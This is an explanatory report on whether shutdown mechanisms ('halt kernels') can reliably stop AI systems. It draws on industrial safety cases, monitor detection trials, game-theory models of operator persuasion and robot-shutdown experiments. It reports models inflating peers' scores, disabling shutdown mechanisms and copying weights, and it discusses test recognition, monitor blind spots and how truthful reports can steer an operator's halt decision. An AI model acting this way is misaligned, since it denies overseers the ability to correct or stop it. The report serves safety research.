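An emissions test works like a slow safety trip. Instruments measure a car's exhaust emissions, and if they exceed the legal limit, the regulator can keep the car off the market. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the test and turned on the full emissions controls only while it lasted. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, cars with 2.0-litre engines emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard in normal driving, and cars with 3.0-litre engines at up to nine times. Yacobucci (2015), writing for Congress, gives the EPA's range for the 2.0-litre cars as 10 to 40 times.

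The cars really were clean during the test, so the instruments could measure correctly and nobody had to tamper with them. The cars would have failed the same limit if the same instruments had measured them in ordinary driving. This is truthful inducement. Ten analysers from ten manufacturers, all producing signed readings, would still have shown that the cars were clean during the test.

The discrepancy came to light when people measured the cars' emissions in use. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that doubts about those emissions came in 2014 from a West Virginia University team and its partner, the International Council on Clean Transportation. The first of these cars had then been on sale for about five years. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would add screening for such software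 to its compliance checks.

People carried out the deception, and Volkswagen accepted responsibility for its employees' actions in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice. The software only had to recognise the test and behave differently during it. A halt kernel could be vulnerable in the same way if its trigger condition depends on periodic audits of an AI's work and the AI can tell which tasks the auditors will examine. The audits would have to cover ordinary work, under conditions that the AI can't distinguish from those of its unaudited work.

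### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

No one was trying to deceive anyone at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow through a pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. The tank's gauge showed the level on a control room screen and could set off three alarms at successively higher levels. A separate high-level switch above these was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically.

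At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck. The reading on the screen stayed constant while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms could sound. The switch didn't respond either, and at about 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped and formed a vapour cloud that exploded just after six o'clock. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody. These details come from *Buncefield*, the official account that the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards, published in 2011.

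If the gauge had shown the true level, it would have set off its alarms in the two and a half hours before the spill. Even if the supervisors had ignored every alarm, a working switch would then have started the automatic shutdown, but the switch didn't work, so the shutdown never received a signal.

The switch failed because a padlock was missing. The padlock was meant to hold the switch's test lever in its working position, and without it the lever could drop and disable the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and the supplier had not told them otherwise. In normal operation, a high-level switch is silent whether it is working or disabled, so the supervisors had no sign that anything was wrong.

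The gauge, in contrast, had failed often and visibly. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't always log the fault. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the failings of each device made the depot depend more on the other. People who hadn't examined both the gauge and the switch could think that each was an adequate backup for the other.

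Buncefield also shows a limit of fail-closed design, because the stuck gauge kept supplying a figure that was on time, readable and wrong. Checking the level against the filling data could have caught the error, since the level must rise in a tank that is receiving petrol and releasing none. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the two were inconsistent. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the installed system already had a function for comparing expected and actual movements, but it seems nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912.

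Consistency checks catch broken instruments well but are less reliable against an adversary, who can choose false readings that agree with one another, as in the covert attacks described in the previous section.

### Separate sensors and the beta factor

The process industries have mainly responded by keeping safety equipment separate from the equipment that runs the plant. The COMAH Competent Authority draws this lesson from the 2005 Buncefield explosion and from an earlier inquiry into that year's Texas City refinery explosion. It says protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on an operator to respond to an alarm.

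The international standard IEC 61511 turns this principle into design requirements for chemical, oil and gas plants. It distinguishes the control system, which runs the process, from the safety instrumented system, the sensors, logic and valves that bring the plant to a safe state. As a rule, the two must be separate enough that a fault in the control system can't compromise the safety system. If a sensor's failure could both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, designers may share the sensor between the two systems only after showing by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable.

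Two separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. One technician may miscalibrate both, or a cold night may freeze both sensing lines. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A simple way to estimate it is with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a sensor's failures that come from a cause that disables the other sensors too.

Suppose two sensors watch the same pressure, either one can trip the plant, and each fails to respond once in every 100 demands. (A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs to trip.) If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or once in 10,000 demands. Now let p be the failure probability of one sensor. A shared cause disables both with probability βp, while separate causes happen to coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². The probability that the plant fails to trip is approximately

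βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β at 10 per cent, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081, so the pair fails about once in 925 demands. That is nearly 11 times as often as it would if the two failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both sensors fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 demands |
| 1% | 5,050 demands |
| 5% | 1,690 demands |
| 10% | 925 demands |
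| 100% | 100 demands |

A third sensor of the same kind hardly helps. With β at 10 per cent, and assuming that a shared cause disables all three, the failure rate only improves from once in 925 demands to once in 999. Nearly all the remaining risk is in the βp term, which can be reduced only by making each sensor more reliable or removing what the sensors have in common.

Engineers usually estimate β from failure records or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, the parent standard, assigns a lower β for features such as separate cables and different measuring technologies, and produces values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors. Maintenance and management can also be shared causes of failure, as at Buncefield. The gauge and the switch there worked on different principles, but the same contractor maintained both, and no manager was tracking the condition of either.

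### Where the American nuclear rule begins

A safety trip can fail even when its inputs are correct. In February 1983, the automatic scram, which stops a reactor's chain reaction quickly by inserting control rods, failed twice in four days at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75*, the signal to stop was valid both times, but neither of the two circuit breakers opened. Poor maintenance had worn out the same kind of relay in each. Operators shut the reactor down by hand.

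In 1984 the Commission adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.62, that requires backup equipment in case the normal scram fails. The details depend on the type of reactor. Boiling water reactors, for example, need a second system for inserting the rods that is independent of the normal trip system and diverse from it, meaning that it uses different equipment. *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies these requirements "from sensor output to the final actuation device".

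The duty therefore starts at the sensor's output and excludes the sensor itself. Miraglia (1990), in *Request for CRGR Review of the BWROG Appeal of the Staff Position*, confirms that the Commission's staff interpret it this way. The normal trip system and its backup may share a sensor and the pipes and valves that connect it to the process. If that sensor shows a normal water level when the level is dangerously low, both systems can receive the same wrong reading, and neither will act, even though their electronics are different.

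Reactor owners disputed where the sensor ends. Many plants used the same model of trip unit in both systems. A trip unit compares the sensor's signal with a set value and sends the trip signal when the measurement reaches it, so it does much the same job as a halt kernel's trigger condition. The BWR Owners' Group's *Appeal From Staff Decision Requiring Total Equipment Diversity Under ATWS Rule* argued that the trip unit was part of the sensor and therefore exempt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1990) rejected the appeal.

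The staff had good reasons for their position. Miraglia mentions a manufacturing change that could stop this model of trip unit from working under certain conditions and might have affected both systems at once. The staff had also believed that, in boiling water reactors, the equipment not covered by the rule was largely diverse, but when they checked, they found identical trip units in every channel that would automatically stop the reactor after a loss of feedwater, the water supply that keeps the reactor covered. The existing risk studies were little help because they left out failures common to the two systems or modelled them in very little detail.

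Two separately written halt kernels on different processors would satisfy a rule worded like this one even if both read the same power meter. A rule for halt kernels should therefore also cover the sensors that supply their inputs.

### When the controlled system is the common cause

These rules deal mainly with equipment that breaks and people who make mistakes. Security requirements came later, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires an assessment of how attackers might compromise the safety system. Even then, the attacker is somebody other than the process under control, because a physical process such as filling a petrol tank doesn't try to disable its own gauge.

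Separation carries over best to AI because it works whatever the reason for the interference. If an AI has no physical or software route to a power meter, its calibration or the cable to the halt kernel, it can't forge the readings. The recorded readings at Natanz would not have affected a pressure switch wired directly to a feed valve, with no data link to the infected controllers, so the attackers would have needed a second way in. But someone must maintain the separate equipment even though it is rarely needed, and Buncefield shows how easily people neglect it.

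The beta factor is poorly suited to AI shutdown because using it means assuming that failures happen at a steady rate, whether or not the plant is in danger. A planning system can leave the sensors alone for months and interfere only when a true reading would stop it. The sensors might then pass every routine check and still fail on the first demand that matters. No failure record gives the right value of p for this case, let alone β.

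Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the AI can control a data link that both sensors share, and that it will use that control to prevent a halt whenever the kernel ought to trigger one. With the sensors from the earlier example and β at 10 per cent, the halt fails about once in 47 demands. Sensors that never break would only improve this to once in 50. The 2 per cent is invented, and nobody has a sound method for measuring the real figure. But the calculation shows that effort should go into removing the shared link.

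Diversity, meaning different sensors running different software, gives partial protection. A flaw in one sensor may not exist in the other, so an AI trying to evade a halt may have to find two flaws instead of one, which is harder if its time or skill is limited. Diversity gives no protection when both sensors accurately measure the wrong thing, as in Volkswagen's tests.

Routine testing needs the most rethinking for AI shutdown. Safety engineers rely on it heavily. An appendix to the task force report behind the nuclear rule left the sensor portion out of its analysis, giving as a reason that continuous monitoring and frequent tests had a good chance of finding shared faults. That is reasonable for a worn part, which is just as worn during a test as in normal use. But a system that can recognise a test may behave differently during it, so a good result is only evidence about its behaviour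 during tests. Engineers can still check the meter and its wiring with the AI disconnected, but this won't show whether the AI interferes with this equipment when it is running.

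## Can another AI's verdict be trusted as the trigger?

A meter can measure how much power an AI system draws or how much data it sends, but it can't detect a deliberate flaw in code the system has just written. Finding one requires reading the code, and the agents at a large AI company write more code than the staff can read. Companies therefore have a monitor, usually another AI model, read much of it. The monitor's verdict could then trigger a halt.

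### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read a record of the system's actions, such as the commands it ran and the files it changed. It can read the system's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can also read activations, the numbers that pass between the model's artificial neurons as it computes. An activation monitor is usually a small program trained to recognise the pattern that accompanies a behaviour such as deception.

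| Material | Who produces it | How the untrusted system can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | The system chooses the actions, and separate software can record them | It can choose actions that each look harmless |
| Chain of thought | The system writes it | It can leave things out or write something misleading |
| Activations | The system's own computation produces them, and the operator's software copies them | It can't write them as freely as text, but training can change what the patterns mean |

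The untrusted system writes or chooses most of what the monitor judges. The record of actions is the hardest part to fake, provided that software outside the system's control logs each command as it runs. The system's own summary of what it did could be false.

A model's chain of thought can be useful evidence because current models seem to need it for hard problems, although nothing forces a model to write down what it is really computing. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test in which the model did mathematics problems without writing out any working. It solved about half of the problems that take a person 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. If planning is similarly limited, a plan that would take a person days to work out has to appear in text somewhere.

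*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that mathematics is unlikely to be where hidden reasoning pays off most. Deciding whether to cheat on a task takes little thought, and a model has more to gain from hiding that thought than from hiding its work on a mathematics problem. METR also wanted tests that pushed the model harder to reason without writing its reasoning down.

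Training can also make the chain of thought a less reliable sign of what a model will do. If developers reward reasoning that looks acceptable, a model can learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it then does. This pressure seems hard to avoid in practice. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists considerable exposure of the chain of thought to grading among the issues in that report.

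A monitor that reads a model's activations can detect things that a text-only monitor would miss. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's researchers found internal signs that its model Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing, although the model had written nothing about it. But the text of these transcripts can't be used to confirm that the tools read the activations correctly, and suspecting a test is not alone a reason to halt. A kernel would need an activation pattern that reliably accompanies dangerous conduct, including kinds that nobody had examples of when the monitor was trained.

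### Attacks that never raise an alarm

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the most informative detection figures, which it attributes to Anthropic. The company ran each of 40 purpose-built simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials.

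If the monitor instead had a 50% chance of catching any attack in each trial, and the trials were independent, an attack would escape detection in all ten trials with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

| Result over ten trials | Reported number of attacks | Expected number if each trial were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Never caught | 20 | 0.04 |
| Caught in some trials | 12 | 39.9 |
| Caught every time | 8 | 0.04 |

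If the monitor caught each of the 12 intermediate attacks between one and nine times, its overall success rate in a single trial was between 23 and 47 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss. Even at 23 per cent, only about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten trials if the trials were independent. The misses are therefore systematic. Some attacks have features that the monitor can't recognise as harmful, so it misses them again on the next reading.

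Running the same monitor repeatedly is like installing several sensors of the same make on the same pipe. It helps with the 12 attacks that the monitor sometimes catches. It may also help with a few of the 20 that escaped all ten trials, since an attack that the monitor catches one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of doing so. For most of the 20, more readings would mainly add false alarms. If each reading wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks, and the kernel halts when any of ten independent readings raises a flag, it will halt nearly 1 in 100 harmless tasks.

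Anthropic's February 2026 report describes other tests with much better results. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model that reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents. It caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks. It also caught all 37 simple attacks supplied by the UK's AI Security Institute, 98 per cent of 46 attacks from another outside group, and all five attacks that staff made by editing real transcripts. Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation and says that staff did not refine the edited transcripts against a monitor.

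The figures of 91 per cent and less than half can both be right, because a detection rate depends on the attacks as well as the monitor and can change a great deal when somebody writes new ones. Designers who use a verdict as a trigger need to know the rate for the attacks that the untrusted system would choose, which they can't estimate with confidence from any test set. Recent models can sometimes evade monitoring, according to preliminary results from METR, whose staff also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking Anthropic's system, Axios reports.

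A monitor with systematic blind spots can still be useful. If an AI picked five of the 40 attacks at random, the chance that all five would be among the 20 the monitor never caught is about 1 in 42. An AI that has to do many different suspicious things before it can cause serious harm therefore runs a considerable risk of being caught. The monitor gives much less protection when one well-chosen act is enough to cause that harm.

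### What an error rate can guarantee

Engineers can still give a guarantee for a monitor that makes mistakes at random. According to Al-Eryani, a 2026 paper by S. Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor with three measured properties: how often it misses danger, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes to respond. Kaczmarek uses these to derive a limit on the probability of failure over a fixed period.

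A much simpler limit of the same kind applies to a monitor that misses each dangerous event with probability m. If N dangerous events occur in a year, the probability that it misses at least one is at most N × m. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and 20 events, this is at most 2 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the miss rate measured in tests also applies to events in use. An untrusted system that chooses those events can make this assumption false. In the trials that Axios reports, the average attack escaped a single reading between 53 and 77 per cent of the time, but an AI that always chose from the 20 undetected attacks would have escaped every reading. In that case m equals 1 and the limit guarantees nothing. The AI would have to know or guess which attacks the monitor misses, which may be easier when the two are closely related and trained in much the same way, as Opus 4.5 and Opus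 4.6 are.

Al-Eryani's Proposition 3 does not use error rates. It concerns a monitor that bases its verdict only on the messages of AI agents and on models of those agents. The adversary can reach all of these inputs, so the monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, however accurate it is when everyone is honest.

His example is a proposal for mobile phone networks in which each agent receives a trust score based on how well its stated beliefs match what the other agents expect. He built a version with five agents, each watching some of the network's channels, and ran his hidden-overload attack against it. Every agent correctly reported what its channels implied, so the reports were consistent. The network became unsafe at step 16, and its load deviation eventually reached 35.1, where 1 means overload. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48. When he instead falsified one agent's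 report, that agent's score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02.

The scoring system therefore catches an agent that disagrees with the others but can miss a group that the adversary has misled together. The experiment is weaker than the proposition, because a monitor that acted on any score below one half would have reacted at some point in the run, though it might also have halted a healthy network.

Proposition 3 assumes that the adversary can influence every input, so how far it applies to AI companies' monitors depends on what those monitors read. The assumption is fair for a monitor that reads only an agent's chain of thought and its reports on its own work. It doesn't hold for a monitor that also sees a command log kept by separate software, because the agent can choose which commands to run but can't invent or delete log entries. Al-Eryani makes a similar point about phone networks, endorsing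 the advice to tie at least one agent in each control loop to hardware counters.

The proposition also assumes that the adversary can write anything in its messages without any penalty. A model that needs its chain of thought to plan is more constrained, because the text has to work as a plan while looking innocent to the monitor. This is a reason to expect some detections even from a monitor that reads only the chain of thought. A tolerance of zero means only that nobody can guarantee a detection, so detections may still happen.

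### Monitors that protect other models

So far this report has assumed that the monitor is honest but sometimes mistaken. But a monitor is usually a large learned system itself, so nobody can prove much about its behaviour either. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested whether AI models would judge other models fairly when an unfavourable verdict led to a shutdown.

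*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers invented a company called OpenBrain and gave one model the job of evaluating another, or of managing the server files that held the other's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). In each scenario, doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent the shutdown. The information it had about their relationship came from documents in the simulated workplace.

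All seven models tested, from six companies, protected their peers at significant rates. Some raised the scores of poorly performing peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. Others changed settings to disable the shutdown mechanism or copied a peer's weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records showed good past dealings with the peer. Gemini 3 Pro copied the peer's weights in up to 97 per cent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that could lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown.

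The inflated scores most closely match the problem with a halt kernel, although neither of these two rates is about scoring. For example, a verified kernel that shuts a model down when its score falls below 60 would let the model run if the monitor changed a 55 to a 65.

These results call for some caution. Kahn mentions Google DeepMind research, published a few weeks earlier, on similar findings about models that try to prevent their own shutdown. The research traced much of that behaviour to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. When that language was absent, the scheming almost disappeared. Song replies that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the weight-copying scenario in two software tools that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights.

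The scenarios nevertheless gave the models a relationship with a peer and told them clearly what a low score would do. All seven models also protected peers with which they had a bad history, but they protected trusted peers much more strongly. A company could reduce this effect by giving its monitor no history with the system it judges and not telling it what happens after a bad verdict, though a capable monitor might still work out the consequences. Song says her team does not know why the models behave this way. The possible explanations range from role-playing to a real tendency to preserve other models, so it is hard to predict whether changing the prompt would be enough.

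Some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. A company that tests its monitor under obvious supervision could therefore overestimate the monitor's honesty, much as emissions tests overestimated how clean Volkswagen's cars were. But the researchers learned a good deal from a scratch pad they had told the models was private, where Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Companies could read their monitors' chains of thought too, but a second monitor would have to do most of the reading.

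Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. It found nothing of concern in these small tests, and Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. METR expects that models can recognise such scenarios as artificial, so it gives the result little weight without evidence of how often they do so and how this affects them. It also points out that a prompt or signal that makes one copy of a model misbehave might also make the copy monitoring it misbehave.

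METR recommends using several different models for important reviews, with people checking their judgments, to reduce both collusion and shared mistakes. Safety engineers seek the same diversity in sensors. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz results suggest that using different models has a limit, since models from six companies all protected their peers.

Developers also don't rely on monitors alone. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Harm requires both, so its probability can be small even if each of these is modest. But the two probabilities are not fully independent, because a model that could hide bad intentions from the first assessment would probably also be better at getting past a monitor. Anthropic concludes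 that the overall risk is very low, but it also reports errors in its monitoring and other processes and says that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

For a halt kernel, treating the monitor as one layer means that an unfavorable verdict may cause a halt, but a favorable one must never cancel a halt triggered by another channel. A monitor that protects the untrusted system can then withhold its own alarm, but it can't stop a power meter from triggering a halt.

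### Ten thousand alarms a week

A kernel that halts on every bad verdict will also halt on false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a company's agents carry out a million tasks a week, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real, and the kernel would halt the system roughly once a minute.

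No company would accept a monitor that halts its AI about 10,000 times a week, almost always in error. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but even a hundredfold cut in false alarms would leave about 14 false halts a day, and the monitor would probably miss some of the nine real cases it had caught before. The company could also have people check each alarm before anything stops. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all 10,000 would keep about 42 people busy full-time.

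The example is close to current practice. Anthropic's monitor for coding agents raised about 10,000 alarms a week as of February 2026, although the company had found no action in real use that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage it was looking for. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed common types of false alarm and summarised the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

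Each step after the first alarm can lose a real attack. Anthropic had tested the monitor that raises the alarms but not the model that filters them. If the filter and the summaries each kept 90 per cent of the real attacks (another invented figure), a detection rate of 91 per cent would fall to about 74 per cent before a person looked at the alarms. Incomplete coverage lowers the rate further. For most employees, the monitor ran on at least 10 per cent of the agents' code edits and commands, though it saw more than that because each run also reviewed everything earlier in the session. METR recommends raising the 10 per cent to nearly 100, which would also increase the number of alarms.

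Anthropic's arrangement reviews work after it has happened, so it can support an investigation but can't stop an act in progress. OpenAI says its goal is a fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Currently, Axios reports, an AI monitor reads the chains of thought of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but it made that claim after it knew what the agents had done.

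The 30-minute rule handles doubt sensibly, because an alert that nobody can explain leads to a pause. However, it can delay a halt by up to half an hour, which is acceptable for a slow intrusion but too long for an act that takes seconds. The clock also starts only when the monitor raises an alert, so an attack of the kind that escaped detection in all ten trials would never start it.

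## Can an operator's decision to halt be kept free of the AI's influence?

After an alert reaches an operator, the system stops only if the operator decides to halt it and the command reaches the kernel. Engineers can protect the command well, with a digital signature or a button wired straight to the kernel. These measures do not protect the decision, which depends on what the operator knows and believes. In June 2026, staff judged that one alert did not require a halt, so a better-protected button would have made no difference.

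Operators learn much of what they know about an AI agent from the agent itself. They read its summary of the task, ask it why it opened a file, and weigh its answer. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) points out that leaving shutdown to people works only if they can judge well whether the AI should stop and then act on that judgement. He does not assume either, because an AI can be hard to assess and people may not want to lose the benefits of a running system.

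### How true reports can lead to unsafe runs

Kamenica and Gentzkow's economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) models how someone can steer a decision without saying anything false. In its opening example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly. The judge knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, yet she convicts 60 per cent of all defendants.

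The same numbers fit a shutdown decision. Suppose an operator lets an AI system run only if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, and starts out believing that the chance is 30 per cent. The AI wants to run in either case. It chooses a test that it always passes when it is safe and passes three times in seven when it is not. Over 100 such decisions, the results are:

| Test result | System is safe | System is unsafe | Total |
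|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After a pass, the operator is exactly 50 per cent sure that the system is safe, since 30 of the 60 passes come from safe systems. That is just enough for the operator to let the system run, so it runs 60 per cent of the time, and half of those runs are unsafe. This happens even though every test result is accurate and the operator knows the pass rates.

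If the AI chose a test that passed more than three in seven unsafe systems, the operator would halt even the systems that passed. When unsafe systems pass with probability p, a system that passes is safe with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7p), which is at least 0.5 only if p is at most 3/7. If every system passed, the operator would learn nothing from the test and would never let the system run. A perfect test would let it run 30 per cent of the time, and the AI's choice of test doubles that to 60 per cent.

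By her own standards, the operator does no worse with the test than if she had ignored the AI. If she ignored it, she would halt every time, which is a mistake in the 30 cases where the system is safe. With the test, she instead makes 30 mistakes by letting the system run when it is unsafe. Her 50 per cent threshold means she considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad. But people who would be harmed by an unsafe run may disagree, and for them the test has made things worse.

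A stricter operator gets a better test. If she initially puts the probability of safety at 30 per cent, and gives permission only when that probability reaches at least t, the AI can obtain permission in at most 0.3/t of all cases.

| Probability of safety required | Share of unsafe systems that can pass | Permitted runs per 100 | Unsafe runs per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 in 7 | 60 | 30 |
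| 75% | 1 in 7 | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 in 21 | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 in 231 | 30.3 | 0.3 |

In this model, being strict has no downside for the operator, because the AI responds with a more accurate test and all 30 safe systems still run. In practice, there may be no test that catches 230 of 231 unsafe systems, and a strict operator would then halt many safe ones.

The economist Matthew Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who especially dislikes convicting the innocent. If a wrongful conviction is twice as bad for her as a correct verdict is good, her threshold rises to 75 per cent and the conviction rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Robertson also shows that the prosecutor's success depends heavily on knowing exactly how much she dislikes such errors. An AI that designed its test for a 50 per cent threshold would never get permission from an operator who required 75, because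 a pass would leave the operator only 50 per cent confident. An AI that is unsure of the threshold therefore has a reason to offer a more informative test.

The assurance that the operator does no worse depends on strong assumptions. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) assumes a decision maker who understands how the information came about and responds to it rationally. If the operator instead takes any pass as proof of safety, the AI can choose a test that every system passes. All 70 unsafe systems then run, and the operator does worse than if she had ignored the test.

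The operator's starting belief also matters. If she begins 60 per cent confident that the system is safe, she already lets it run, so the AI does best by giving her no useful information. All 100 systems then run, and 40 are unsafe. A company that uses an AI system every day is probably closer to this case than to the sceptical judge, because the system is already running and someone needs a reason to stop it.

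The model overstates the AI's control over testing by letting it choose any test, when engineers design most tests of AI systems. An agent has more freedom to choose which findings it mentions, which files it shows and which explanation it puts first.

### Would a helpful AI leave the decision to people?

The prosecutor's aims differ from the judge's. Building an AI that wants what its operator wants might avoid the whole problem. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such an AI would let a person switch it off.

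In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it is uncertain what that is. Suppose it assigns an 80 per cent probability to the action being worth 10 to her and a 20 per cent probability to it being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

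Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The robot gains from waiting because it learns from the human's choice.

The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 8 − 12q, which drops below 4 once q exceeds one third. A robot that wanted the best for her would then bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake, but they reach a similar conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer its passenger an off switch. The more certain the robot is about what the human wants, the fewer mistakes it takes to make bypassing her the better choice.

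The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion program is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs for both of them:

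| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the operator should refuse on version 1.0, where running the program has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. Their overall average is then 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones. She can then infer from any request that the program is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, the highest they can reach. An AI that fully shares her goals will therefore run the program without asking her half the time.

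The obvious remedy is for the AI to tell the human which program it has. Garber and colleagues show that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to her without loss. But adding a channel that carries only part of this information can make the AI defer less often. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can have the same effect, although extra information never lowers the pair's expected payoff. Partial communication is the realistic case, because an agent that has spent a day reading a company's records can't convey everything it has read to an operator in half an hour.

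In these games, the AI has good intentions and, in Garber and colleagues' version, can consult a perfectly rational human without penalty. A halt kernel is meant to work without any assumptions about the AI's intentions. The games show that even an AI with the right goals could have reasons to take a decision away from people who know less than it does.

### Switching off a robot that objects

An operator who decides that a machine should stop must still press the switch. Two laboratory experiments tested whether people hesitate to do so when the machine asks them not to.

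In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), each participant spent eight minutes solving a puzzle with a small talking robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room. Participants were told that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

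All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been clever and agreeable during the game, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. The robot begged not to be switched off in every condition, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the begging. Each group had only 8 to 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise interpreting the results with great care.

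*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of a robot's objection to being switched off. Its 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a robot and then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot objected and said it was scared of not waking up again.

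Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot protest left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no protest. Those who switched it off waited an average of 10.0 seconds after a protest and 4.7 seconds without one. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or said they had been free to choose.

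That last answer suggests one reason the experiments had different results. Bartneck's participants were instructed to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann's were invited to. The robots, tasks and people also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence for procedures that tell an operator to halt over those that merely allow it.

Leaving either robot on did no harm, so a student in the laboratory had much less reason to act than an operator watching an intrusion in progress. The hesitation could still matter, because a fast-moving system can do more damage if the command comes 20 seconds later.

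### How persuasive is AI in conversation?

A current AI model can do much more than plead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the University of Oxford.

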